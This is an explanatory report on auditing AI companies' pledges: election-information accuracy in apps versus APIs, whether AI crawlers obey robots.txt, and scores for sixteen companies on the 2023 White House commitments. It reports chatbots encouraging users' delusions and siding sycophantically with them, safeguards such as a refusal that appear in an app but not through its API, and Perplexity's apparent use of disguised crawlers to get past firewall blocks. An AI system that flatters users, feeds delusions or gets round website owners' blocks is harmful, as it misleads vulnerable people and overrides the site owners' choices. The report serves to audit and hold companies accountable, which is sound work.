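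A chatbot can have a high error rate without its developer having broken a promise. Anthropic wrote that it wanted Claude's election information to be accurate and reliable, which states a goal without committing to a particular error rate. OpenAI and Anthropic had also publicised partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, found that these partnerships did not prevent significant errors. ChatGPT, for example, listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. The chatbots often relied on websites that appeared to contain AI-written mistakes, so a chatbot can search the web as promised and still mislead a voter.

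### What lies between a model and its app

A message typed into an app passes through several layers of software that a request to an API may skip. Researchers can imitate some of these layers.

| Layer | What it can change | What a tester with an API can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: hidden instructions that the company adds before the user's message | Tone, refusals, recommended websites | Add a version that has circulated publicly, which may be incomplete or out of date |
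| Filters on questions and answers | Whether the user gets an answer at all | Little, unless the company offers the same filter |
| Web search | How current the facts are | Switch search on, though the app may search differently |
| Routing: software that chooses which model answers | The quality and caution of the answer | Choose one model, without knowing which one the app would have used |
| Memory of earlier chats | How far the answer suits a particular user | Leave it out, or write an invented history |
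| Sampling and reasoning settings | How random the wording is, and how long the model works on an answer | Try several values |

These layers can change the substance of an answer. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked Claude whether climate change was a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while the chatbot firmly rejected the idea.

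### How large the gaps are

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The researchers asked each question five times per interface, always in a new chat, with memory off and web search off or discouraged.

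All seven scored higher through the API than in the app. The average gap was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 6 points. The gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the app.

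The gap varied widely between tests. The largest was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute even when the roles are reversed. The choice of interface sometimes changed which model scored better. On the test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made its answers about as inconsistent as the app's but only narrowed the accuracy gap from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are higher than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps don't cancel out.) Changing the temperature and similar settings had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how long the model reasoned mattered in only one of eight trials.

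On these nine tests, the companies' products did better through the API than in the apps, the opposite of what the companies had suggested. However, none of the tests was about elections, and all were run with search off, so they could not measure the effect of search, which is probably the layer that matters most for questions about deadlines and candidates. Wang and colleagues also could not confirm that each app ran the same version of the model as the API, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

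Another audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), compared how the ChatGPT app and OpenAI's API respond to someone with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second AI model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded every reply. With GPT-4o, the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (such as encouraging a delusion) as the app, and the app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the app was somewhat worse than the API. OpenAI had described the API versions of both models as suitable for evaluating the models in ChatGPT.

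Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with another project's August results, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin, although the name of the API version had not changed. With only 14 conversations in each condition, the exact ratios are uncertain, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

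Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Mainstream biology rejects the claim, so a good answer would be a low score or a refusal. These are some of the average scores from February 2026:

| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
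| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |

Grok was more credulous through the API and Gemini was more credulous on the website, while GPT-5.2 and Claude barely differed between the two. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 5.5, but its answers were erratic, with 0 in thirteen runs and about 40 in the other two. The method may explain part of these gaps, because Scarso and colleagues set the temperature to zero in the API but could not do so on the websites.

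They also saw a safeguard that appeared only on the website. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 website runs but gave it a score of 25 in every API run. A tester with only API access would have seen no refusals.

### Telling a real difference from random variation

If the tester can sort answers by whether they include a promised link, the methods for yes-or-no outcomes are enough. Comparing whole texts requires a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same source, because the wording changes from run to run.

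A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test. It rests on the idea that if two endpoints (addresses to which a program sends requests) run the same system, an answer from one should resemble the other's answers as much as it resembles its own endpoint's. The test has four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to endpoints A and B many times and save every answer.
2. Choose a similarity score for two answers to the same prompt. A simple one counts the positions at which both have the same character.
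3. Calculate the average similarity within A's answers, within B's answers and between the two sets, then combine them:

   MMD² = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

4. Pool the answers to each prompt, randomly relabel them as A's or B's, and recalculate MMD². Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of relabellings that give a value at least as high as the real one.

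If the endpoints are the same, the three averages should be about equal and MMD² should be close to zero. The relabelling in step 4 shows how far from zero MMD² gets by chance.

Suppose a chatbot has only two stock replies to "Where do I vote?", one that sends the user to the state's website and one that lists addresses. The similarity of two replies is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The app sends the user to the website in 8 of 10 tries, and the API does so in 3 of 10. Of the 45 pairs of app replies, 29 match, so their average similarity is 0.644. Of the 45 pairs of API replies, 24 match (0.533). Of the 100 pairs with one reply from each, 38 match (0.38).

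MMD² = 0.644 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.38 ≈ 0.42

About 7% of all possible relabellings give a value this high, so even a difference of 8 out of 10 against 3 out of 10 could be due to chance. If each endpoint gives 20 answers in the same proportions, the figure falls to about 0.4%, and the tester can be fairly confident that the endpoints differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) to check companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. A company might save money by serving a compressed version without telling its customers. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Of the 31 endpoints they tested in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the originals. If all 31 had served the original models, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged only one or two.

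A failed test does not prove that a provider swapped or compressed the model. Research in 2026 found that honest providers' settings can cause false alarms. For example, a provider might run Meta's exact weights but exclude very unlikely words by default. Its answers would be less varied than the original model's, and with enough samples the test would detect the difference. Testers can reduce this risk by matching every setting that the provider discloses. They can also run the original model under several reasonable settings and accuse a provider only if its answers fall outside the resulting range.

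Reaching models through an intermediary is another source of false alarms. Scarso and colleagues first tried OpenRouter, but dropped it when scores differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the developers' own APIs. The De la Fuente and Kirgis studies both used OpenRouter, so some of what they measured may come from the intermediary.

The MMD test is of limited use for judging an election pledge. An app and an API would probably fail it almost every time, because a hidden system prompt changes the wording of answers even when the facts stay the same. The test is better suited to detecting unannounced changes. If a tester had saved a few hundred answers from GPT-5's API in August 2025 and compared them with new ones each week, the test could have shown roughly when the model's behaviour changed.

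### Whether a promise about an app covers the API

The companies' best argument is the wording of their promises. Google's promise named its chatbot and its search answers, and Anthropic promised a pop-up, which an API that returns only text cannot display. Developers also use APIs for many purposes other than informing voters. A newspaper that uses a model to summarise election articles, for example, would have little use for one that declined every election question. Anthropic's terms make developers responsible for checking whether the API's answers suit their purpose, and Meta's guide warned that safeguards can make a model perform worse in developers' products.

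But voters may also use these models without knowing it, in products built by other companies. Proof News argues that the companies put the fewest safeguards on the developer API, the product they hope will be most widely used. Small developers may not have the resources to test it themselves. Some of the companies' statements also cover more than chatbots. OpenAI's pledge not to misrepresent voting processes, as Proof News reported it, was not limited to ChatGPT. A Google spokesperson said the company built "important guardrails" across all its generative AI products, including the developer API, though the API's guardrails may differ from the app's.

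Gemini's errors through the API in 2024 did not breach the wording of Google's pledge to restrict its chatbot, and the lack of a Claude pop-up in the API did not breach the wording of Anthropic's pledge. GPT-4's errors about voting rights are a more plausible breach, because a promise not to misrepresent voting makes as much sense for an API as for an app. The poor API results are still fair grounds for criticizing the companies that left those safeguards out of their APIs.

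A company that tells researchers to test the app should also make such testing possible. AlgorithmWatch could not automate its questions to Gemini or ChatGPT because the companies had imposed technical limits. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 questions every three hours, and they warn that companies' terms of service may forbid such automated testing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told Proof News that "a minimum bar" would be for companies to disclose which safeguards they apply themselves and which they leave to developers. Testers could then tell in advance whether the API was a fair place to test a promise.

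## Whether AI crawlers obey websites' robots.txt files

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and downloads their contents. AI companies run crawlers to collect training data, to build search indexes and to look up pages while a chatbot answers someone's question. A website's owner can ask some or all of them to stay away by putting a text file called robots.txt on the site. A short one might read:

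```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data. The slash in the third line stands for the whole site, so neither crawler should download any of its pages. Adding a folder's name after the slash would limit the ban to that folder, and replacing the crawlers' names with an asterisk would extend it to every crawler.

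The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and a crawler that ignores the file can still download the pages. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new protocol, argues that website owners are using robots.txt, a way of stating preferences, as a licensing system. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost none to cover more than 5% of the text in the web collections the paper discusses, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

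In most places, no law clearly requires crawlers to obey robots.txt. Under the EU's AI Act, developers need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out "in an appropriate manner". But the Act does not specify what counts as appropriate, as *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) points out.

### Crawling and fetching

Many companies promise to obey robots.txt when they collect pages in bulk but not when they fetch one page for a user. The table includes company documentation that Liu and colleagues recorded in an early 2025 update of their study. It also includes later statements described by PPC Land, a marketing news site, and by Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*.

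| Company | Crawling for training or search | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple | Promises to obey | – |
| Anthropic | Promises to obey | Promises to obey |
| ByteDance | No statement found | – |
| Google | Promises to honour an opt-out from AI training | Generally ignores the file |
| Meta | Promises to obey for one crawler, with no statement found for another | Does not promise to obey |
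| OpenAI | Promises to obey | Promised to obey until December 2025, and now states that the rules "may not apply" |
| Perplexity | Promises to obey | Takes the same position as OpenAI |
| xAI | No statement found | No statement found |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also made this promise in 2025 by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to follow robots.txt when they crawl the web for training data. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

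The date of a test can matter as much as its result, because a company can only break a pledge that is in force. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, would obey robots.txt. If the crawler had read a barred page, it would have broken that promise in November 2025 but not in January 2026.

### A website that the tester owns

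A pledge to obey robots.txt is unusually easy to test because the tester can run the websites involved. Anyone can set up two sites with identical pages and use robots.txt to bar crawlers from one and allow them on the other. The tester can choose at random which site gets the ban, which is impossible when comparing two social networks. The web server also logs every request, with the time, the page, the sender's internet address and the name the sender gave.

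The log makes disobedience easier to establish than obedience. A crawler that never visits a barred site may be obeying the ban, or it may never have found the site. The best evidence of obedience is that a crawler downloads robots.txt from the barred site and leaves, but reads the same pages on the site that allows it.

Liu and colleagues ran two test sites from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt barred all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed: two from OpenAI and one each from Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. ByteDance's Bytespider downloaded robots.txt but ignored it, though Liu and colleagues had found no promise from ByteDance to obey it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

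When chatbots were asked to open pages on the test sites, the crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and did not open the pages. Apps that other developers had made for ChatGPT used 23 outside crawlers, of which only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. These visits did not break OpenAI's promise, which covered only its own crawlers, but that would not have helped a website owner who wanted to keep crawlers out.

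*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, found that crawlers complied less with stricter rules, according to Chen and colleagues' summary. It also found that AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. A crawler can comply with a mild rule by accident, for example if it would never have opened the one barred folder anyway, so a ban on the whole site is a better test.

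Chen and colleagues used two of their own websites to test the fetchers behind several companies' APIs between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it downloaded. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and the researchers could not link any request for it to xAI.

The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. This is a fair inference for OpenAI, because its fetcher never read the file and so couldn't follow a ban in it, although OpenAI no longer promised to do so. The evidence on xAI is weaker because its fetcher used the names of ordinary browsers, so the researchers might not have recognised its request for the file. The study shows that Anthropic's fetcher reads robots.txt, but not that it obeys a ban, because the researchers' files allowed every crawler.

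Other data raises doubts about whether AI fetchers always obey robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI companies for access, analysed visits in the first half of 2026. According to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt*, Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, reached barred pages on 9% of sites in Europe and 26% in North America. ChatGPT-User did so on about half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named it.

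The figures for Claude-User matter more for judging pledges because Anthropic still promises to obey robots.txt. But they don't prove that it broke its promise on all those sites. Anthropic's fetcher reuses rules it has already downloaded, so it could miss a recent ban. Some website owners also make mistakes in the file, which Liu and colleagues found on about 1% of the sites they studied. Someone else could also have used Claude-User's name. TollBit has a commercial interest too, since websites have more reason to buy its services if robots.txt doesn't work.

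### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity and ChatGPT

The best-known accusation came in August 2025 from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes complaints from customers who had barred Perplexity, an AI search company, in robots.txt and set up firewall rules to block its two declared crawlers. The customers said Perplexity could still read their pages.

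Cloudflare's staff bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that were not publicly discoverable. They barred all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers with a firewall. When they then asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their contents in detail.

According to Corral and colleagues, Perplexity first tried its declared crawler. When the firewall blocked it, requests arrived that appeared to come from Chrome on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between networks. Cloudflare estimated that there were 3–6 million of these disguised requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20–25 million from the declared crawler.

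The staff ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. When the staff removed the ban from the file but kept a firewall block, the fetcher stopped again, and no disguised requests followed. Like the refusals by Grok's rivals, this result shows only that better conduct was feasible.

OpenAI's good result is also out of date. Liu and colleagues saw ChatGPT's fetcher obey robots.txt in November 2024, and Cloudflare saw the same in 2025. OpenAI then withdrew its promise, and by autumn 2026 Chen and colleagues found that its fetcher no longer requested the file. They used the API, while the earlier tests used ChatGPT, which might explain some of the difference in results. But the simplest explanation is that OpenAI changed its policy and its documentation together.

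Cloudflare sells tools that control crawlers, and its post explained how customers could use them against Perplexity. It did not publish the number of domains or questions it tested, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. It also did not publish the details of how it identified the disguised traffic. Outsiders can easily repeat the basic test, but a different result now would not refute the original, because Perplexity may have changed its behaviour after the post was public, as Cloudflare predicted.

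### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity responded within days in *Agents or Bots?* (2025), arguing that a crawler systematically visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them, while an assistant fetches a page to answer a particular person's question. Perplexity said it used the pages its assistant fetched immediately and did not store them or train on them. It compared its assistant to a web browser and pointed out that Google's user-triggered fetchers also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt.

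This argument has some merit, because the person asking could have opened the page in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt. Chen and colleagues note that the robots.txt standard defines its rules for automated clients and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. Perplexity's pledge covered its search crawler, and by the time Liu and colleagues updated their study, the company had stated in its documentation that its user fetcher ignored the file. Since Cloudflare's staff triggered the visits by asking questions, Perplexity probably did not break its pledge by ignoring robots.txt.

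The comparison with a browser has limits, though. A browser shows the page and any advertisements to the person who asked for it, while an assistant gives a summary to that person, who may never visit the website. Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. This reuse makes their fetchers more like the database-building crawlers that Perplexity described.

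The distinction also doesn't justify disguising a request. If Perplexity was entitled to fetch the page for its user, it could have done so under its own name and accepted a refusal from the firewall. Perplexity answered that Cloudflare had blamed the wrong company. It said the 3–6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a service that rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity accounted for fewer than 45,000 of BrowserBase's requests a day. Perplexity also suggested, as quoted by PC Gamer, that Cloudflare had simply "needed a clever publicity moment".

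If Perplexity's figures are right, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic by a factor of at least 67. But this would not explain why Perplexity's answers about the test domains contained details from pages that no search engine had indexed. Perplexity didn't address in its reply how it had obtained them. Most likely, it fetched the pages itself or had a service such as BrowserBase do it. The test is therefore fairly strong evidence that Perplexity got around the block, but much weaker evidence of how often it did so elsewhere.

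### Who sent the request

A server log records whatever name a crawler gives, even if it is false. In a compliance study, a company that disguises its crawlers will therefore look more compliant than it is, and an outsider who names a crawler "ClaudeBot" can make Anthropic look less compliant.

Suppose a company's named crawler obeys robots.txt on 95 of 100 visits, but the company also sends 50 disguised requests to barred pages. A tester who counts only the named crawler will report a compliance rate of 95%. The true rate is 95 out of 150, or 63%.

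AI crawlers are often disguised as ordinary visitors. In Chen and colleagues' test, xAI's fetcher typically sent six requests per question. The requests were labelled as coming from Safari or Chrome, and together they came from more than a thousand networks. When the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would not have stopped most of them.

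Companies have a reason to hide their crawlers' names, because websites often block visitors that identify themselves as AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compared how popular sites responded to requests sent from a campus network under different names. Sites refused declared AI crawlers 18–28% of the time, depending on the name, compared with 5.7% for an unknown research crawler and 0.2% for an ordinary browser. A company that names its crawlers honestly may therefore get less data than a rival that doesn't.

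Checking the sender's internet address helps expose impostors. OpenAI, Amazon and Apple publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a visitor that identifies itself as GPTBot but uses an address not on OpenAI's list is probably fake. Anthropic did not publish ClaudeBot's addresses when Liu and colleagues checked. Addresses are less useful for detecting automated visitors that look human. TollBit reports that rented cloud browsers look like ordinary human visitors in a website's log. Perplexity's Comet browser appears to send requests from the user's own computer, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, so the log shows the user's home internet address.

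Akamai, which sells protection against crawlers, warns that some AI companies leave some of their scraping to others. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies to trace which crawlers supply chatbots. The sites gave each visitor different details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said she came from Los Angeles, the second crawler had probably supplied the page.

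A chatbot could guess one such detail by luck, so the researchers required at least two matches. They drew each detail from at least 1,000 possibilities, which puts the chance of guessing two particular details at about one in a million.

Of the 22 chatbots tested, 18 gave content that could be traced to at least one crawler. Ten of the 18 gave details that the websites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and six gave details shown to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. Claude's answers, for instance, contained text shown only to Brave's search crawler. Claude's use of Brave was already public. If a website blocks Anthropic's crawlers but allows Brave's, its content may therefore appear in Claude's answers even though Anthropic's crawlers obeyed the ban.

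Seiden and colleagues then barred all crawlers from ten of the sites and took the other ten offline. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups, and only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning content from both. No crawler could have downloaded anything new from the offline sites, so the chatbots or search engines must have collected those pages earlier. They had also collected the other ten sites' pages before the ban, so the results do not show that anyone ignored robots.txt.

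Digital signatures could solve part of the problem by proving who sent a crawler's requests. Corral and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. An impostor could not forge the signature, but a company could still hide its identity by sending unsigned requests.

A better test would combine the strengths of these studies. The tester would set up new websites, bar every crawler (including search engines) from a random half of them before publishing anything, and put different invented facts on each page. The tester would then assign each chatbot a separate set of pages and ask it only about those. If a chatbot repeated a fact from a barred page, its developer must have obtained the page somehow, whatever crawler name appeared in the log. This would work for chatbots that look things up, but a page collected for training may not affect a model's answers for many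 months, if ever, so testers still have to rely mainly on the log for training crawlers.

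## Scoring sixteen companies on the 2023 White House commitments

Researchers can't test some promises from outside, such as one to limit staff access to unreleased models, but they can compare what companies have published about their own conduct. Wang and colleagues did this for all 16 signatories of the White House commitments and found evidence, on average, for just over half of what the companies had promised.

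### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got 1 point on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had taken the action described in the excerpt, and 0 otherwise. The 16 companies received 480 scores in total.

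The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside research. For indicators that concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

Two of the four researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). All four then settled the rest together. About half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, and the scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

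### The results

OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple had the lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 3 | 35% | 6 |
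| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking and detecting AI-made content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

Public reporting counts more than three times as much toward the overall score as rewards for reporting flaws, because it has more indicators. If every commitment counted equally, the average would be 49%.

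The average score for model weights depends on how Palantir, which mainly builds software around other companies' models, is scored. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives an average of 17% and counts Palantir among the eleven companies with no points. But in the appendix, Palantir gets all three points by default because it does not develop frontier models. That raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies with no points.

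Default points also explain much of the 92% average for marking and detecting AI-made content. Eight companies had no image or audio models that the promise could apply to, and all eight got full marks. The other eight averaged about 84%. Palantir got half of its 14 points by default. If only the indicators that applied to it were counted, its score would fall from 47% to 30%.

### Forum members and early signatories

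The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69% compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September.

These two patterns are hard to separate, because six of the first seven signatories belong to the Forum. The other one, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. This suggests signing early mattered less than whatever the Forum's members have in common, but Inflection is only one company.

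The rubric slightly favours the Forum's members, because membership alone earned two of the points for sharing information. Without those two indicators, the averages would be 73% for members and 42% for the others, so most of the gap would remain.

The commitments may simply fit Forum members best. Members develop advanced models, and most have large staffs to write about them. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the commitments fit the first signatories' business practices better. The Forum has also published technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on a different set of questions, also found that Forum members had similar scores, but reported no known evidence that the Forum coordinates what they disclose.

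### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, kept it without publishing anything, or published evidence that the researchers missed.

How much a zero reveals depends on how likely a company that keeps the promise is to publish evidence of it. Suppose that a share c of companies keep a promise, and that researchers find evidence for a share d of those. If no company gets a point without keeping the promise, then:

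share of zeros that are real failures = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c(1 − d))

If half the companies keep the promise and researchers find evidence for 90% of those, about 91% of the companies that score zero have really broken it. If researchers find evidence for only 20%, the figure is 56%, only slightly above the 50% of all companies that broke it.

Promises to reward outsiders for reporting flaws are probably closer to the first case, since a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise the reward. But some companies run invitation-only programmes. Cohere mentioned one but got no point because it gave too little detail.

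Security for model weights is closer to the second case. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers but do not clearly state that they use them to protect their own models. Both scored zero, though they probably use at least some of these services. Meta scored zero partly because it had described plans for detecting insider threats without showing that it had carried them out. Meta also publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the commitment protected those weights only until their release.

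Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish. If a company released a model covered by the pledge and didn't report its limitations, the missing report is itself a breach. But some of these zeros are debatable. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety test results for their flagship models but got no point because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Companies had promised to report tests of dangerous capabilities only where it was "responsible to publicly disclose" them. It is also unclear whether every flagship was powerful enough for the pledge to apply, since Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model.

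### The case for and against scoring documents

The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also consider it fair to use only the companies' own documents, because each company then controls its own score.

The researchers accept some secrecy about security but argue that most companies could disclose more without harming themselves, since at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights. This argument is persuasive for basic facts. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, for example, and knowing this would do little to help someone steal the weights. The argument is less persuasive for details of how such a programme works, and one company's decision to publish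 doesn't prove that every other company could safely do the same.

A company's control over its own score is also a weakness, because it rewards good publicity. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for public agencies, treats the sheets as communication rather than objective descriptions of the products. The scores call for the same caution, because a point shows that a company published a suitable statement, but the researchers usually could not check whether it was true.

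Some points also required much more than others. Every company got a point for joining a government-run safety consortium. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI, although OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education. Wang and colleagues withheld that point from OpenAI because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

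Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small changes in judgement can move a company's score noticeably. The text of one version of the paper gives Microsoft 83.3%, but the indicators in its table add up to 73.3%, the figure in the published version. That is a difference of three indicators. A gap as small as the single indicator between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore means little, but the 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple is much harder to dismiss.

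Researchers can also ask companies directly. The answers can reveal things that documents leave out, but they are still the companies' own claims, and researchers depend on the companies' cooperation to get them. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 how they had met the commitments, and six replied. That December, the Brennan Center asked Amazon about its White House and election pledges. In emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), an Amazon manager wrote that staff absences had delayed the company's answer. Only five of nine companies completed a survey for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

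### Provenance scores and product tests

The fifth commitment, on marking and detecting AI-made content, is one of the few where outsiders can compare a company's documents with its products. Its four indicators are marking audio, marking images and video, building a tool to recognise the company's own output, and working with others on standards. Google, Meta and OpenAI each got all four points.

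| Company | Evidence for its points, to the end of 2024 | What later tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, which marks content and detects the marks, and work on industry practices | Gemini marked its images with both metadata and a hidden watermark, and recognised all five of Google's own pictures in a small test |
| Meta | An audio watermark, visible marks on images, a statement about building tools to find AI markers, and work on standards | Its 2026 detector recognised all 40 original images but missed 55% of the cropped versions |
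| OpenAI | Watermarks on audiovisual content, a tool to recognise DALL·E 3 images, and C2PA membership | ChatGPT marked its images, but a tester found no Content Credentials in a Sora video downloaded with the logo |

Google's products mostly match its documents. This match makes the documents more credible, because Google did not control the tests. It doesn't show that Google marks everything it generates or that its detector is always right.

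Meta's results don't contradict its perfect score, because the indicator covers only whether a company has a detection tool, while Reuters tested how well one worked. Even an unreliable tool earns the point. Meta also released that detector 18 months after the cut-off, so the detector's failures can't show that the score was wrong in 2024.

A better reason to question Meta's point for detection is that Wang and colleagues awarded it because Meta mentioned building tools that could identify AI markers at scale. But they gave no point for Apple's plan to label AI images or Meta's plans on insider threats, because neither company had shown that it had carried them out. The tools Meta mentioned were for labelling images on its social networks, so Instagram's failure to label some of Meta AI's own images in March 2026 is relevant to the detection point, even though the White House commitments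 did not require social networks to label anything.

The missing credentials in the Sora video broke OpenAI's promise about Sora, but not necessarily its White House pledge, because the video's visible logo is a kind of watermark. The test also involved a product that OpenAI launched after the scoring period.

When a score and a test from different dates conflict, the company may have exaggerated in 2024, let its practice slip afterwards or failed to extend it to a new product. Researchers would need to score the documents and test the products in the same month to tell these explanations apart.

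They would also need to include companies with lower scores. Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored four out of four, so comparing them can't show whether a higher score predicts better conduct. Apple would be the most useful addition, because it got no points for this commitment. Someone could generate a picture on an iPhone and inspect the file for a mark. If the mark was there, Apple's zero might have reflected poor documentation, or Apple could have added the mark since 2024.

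### Three recommendations and no second round

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- **Fit the company.** Governments should tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations.
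- **Allow public checks.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment.

The third recommendation would do the most to solve the problem of zeros, because if a company had promised to publish a report, failing to publish it would be a breach. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues praise the page but point out that it does not prove Anthropic met their standard or the White House's.

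They also want these reports to explain what a company changed because of its pledge. Their own scores can't show this, because they did not score the companies before the pledges or compare them with companies that never signed.

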